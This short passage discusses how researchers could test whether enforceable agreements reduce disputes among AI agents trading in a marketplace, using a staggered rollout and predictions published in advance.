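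To support a policy claim, the researchers also need data from outside the simulation. For example, a marketplace where AI agents trade might introduce enforceable agreements in some product categories six months before the others. The researchers would publish beforehand how much they expect the agreements to reduce costly disputes, then compare disputes in the two groups of categories. Clifton's observation that enforceable contracts have helped human societies to trade is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because people and courts differ from AI agents and program code in many ways.

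The mechanism claim fails if enforcement doesn't halve the crash rate, or does so with only one wording. If that claim holds in the simulation but disputes in the marketplace fall by less than the researchers predicted, the policy claim fails. The researchers should then check how many agents signed an agreement, because agents that expect to win a dispute may refuse to sign one.
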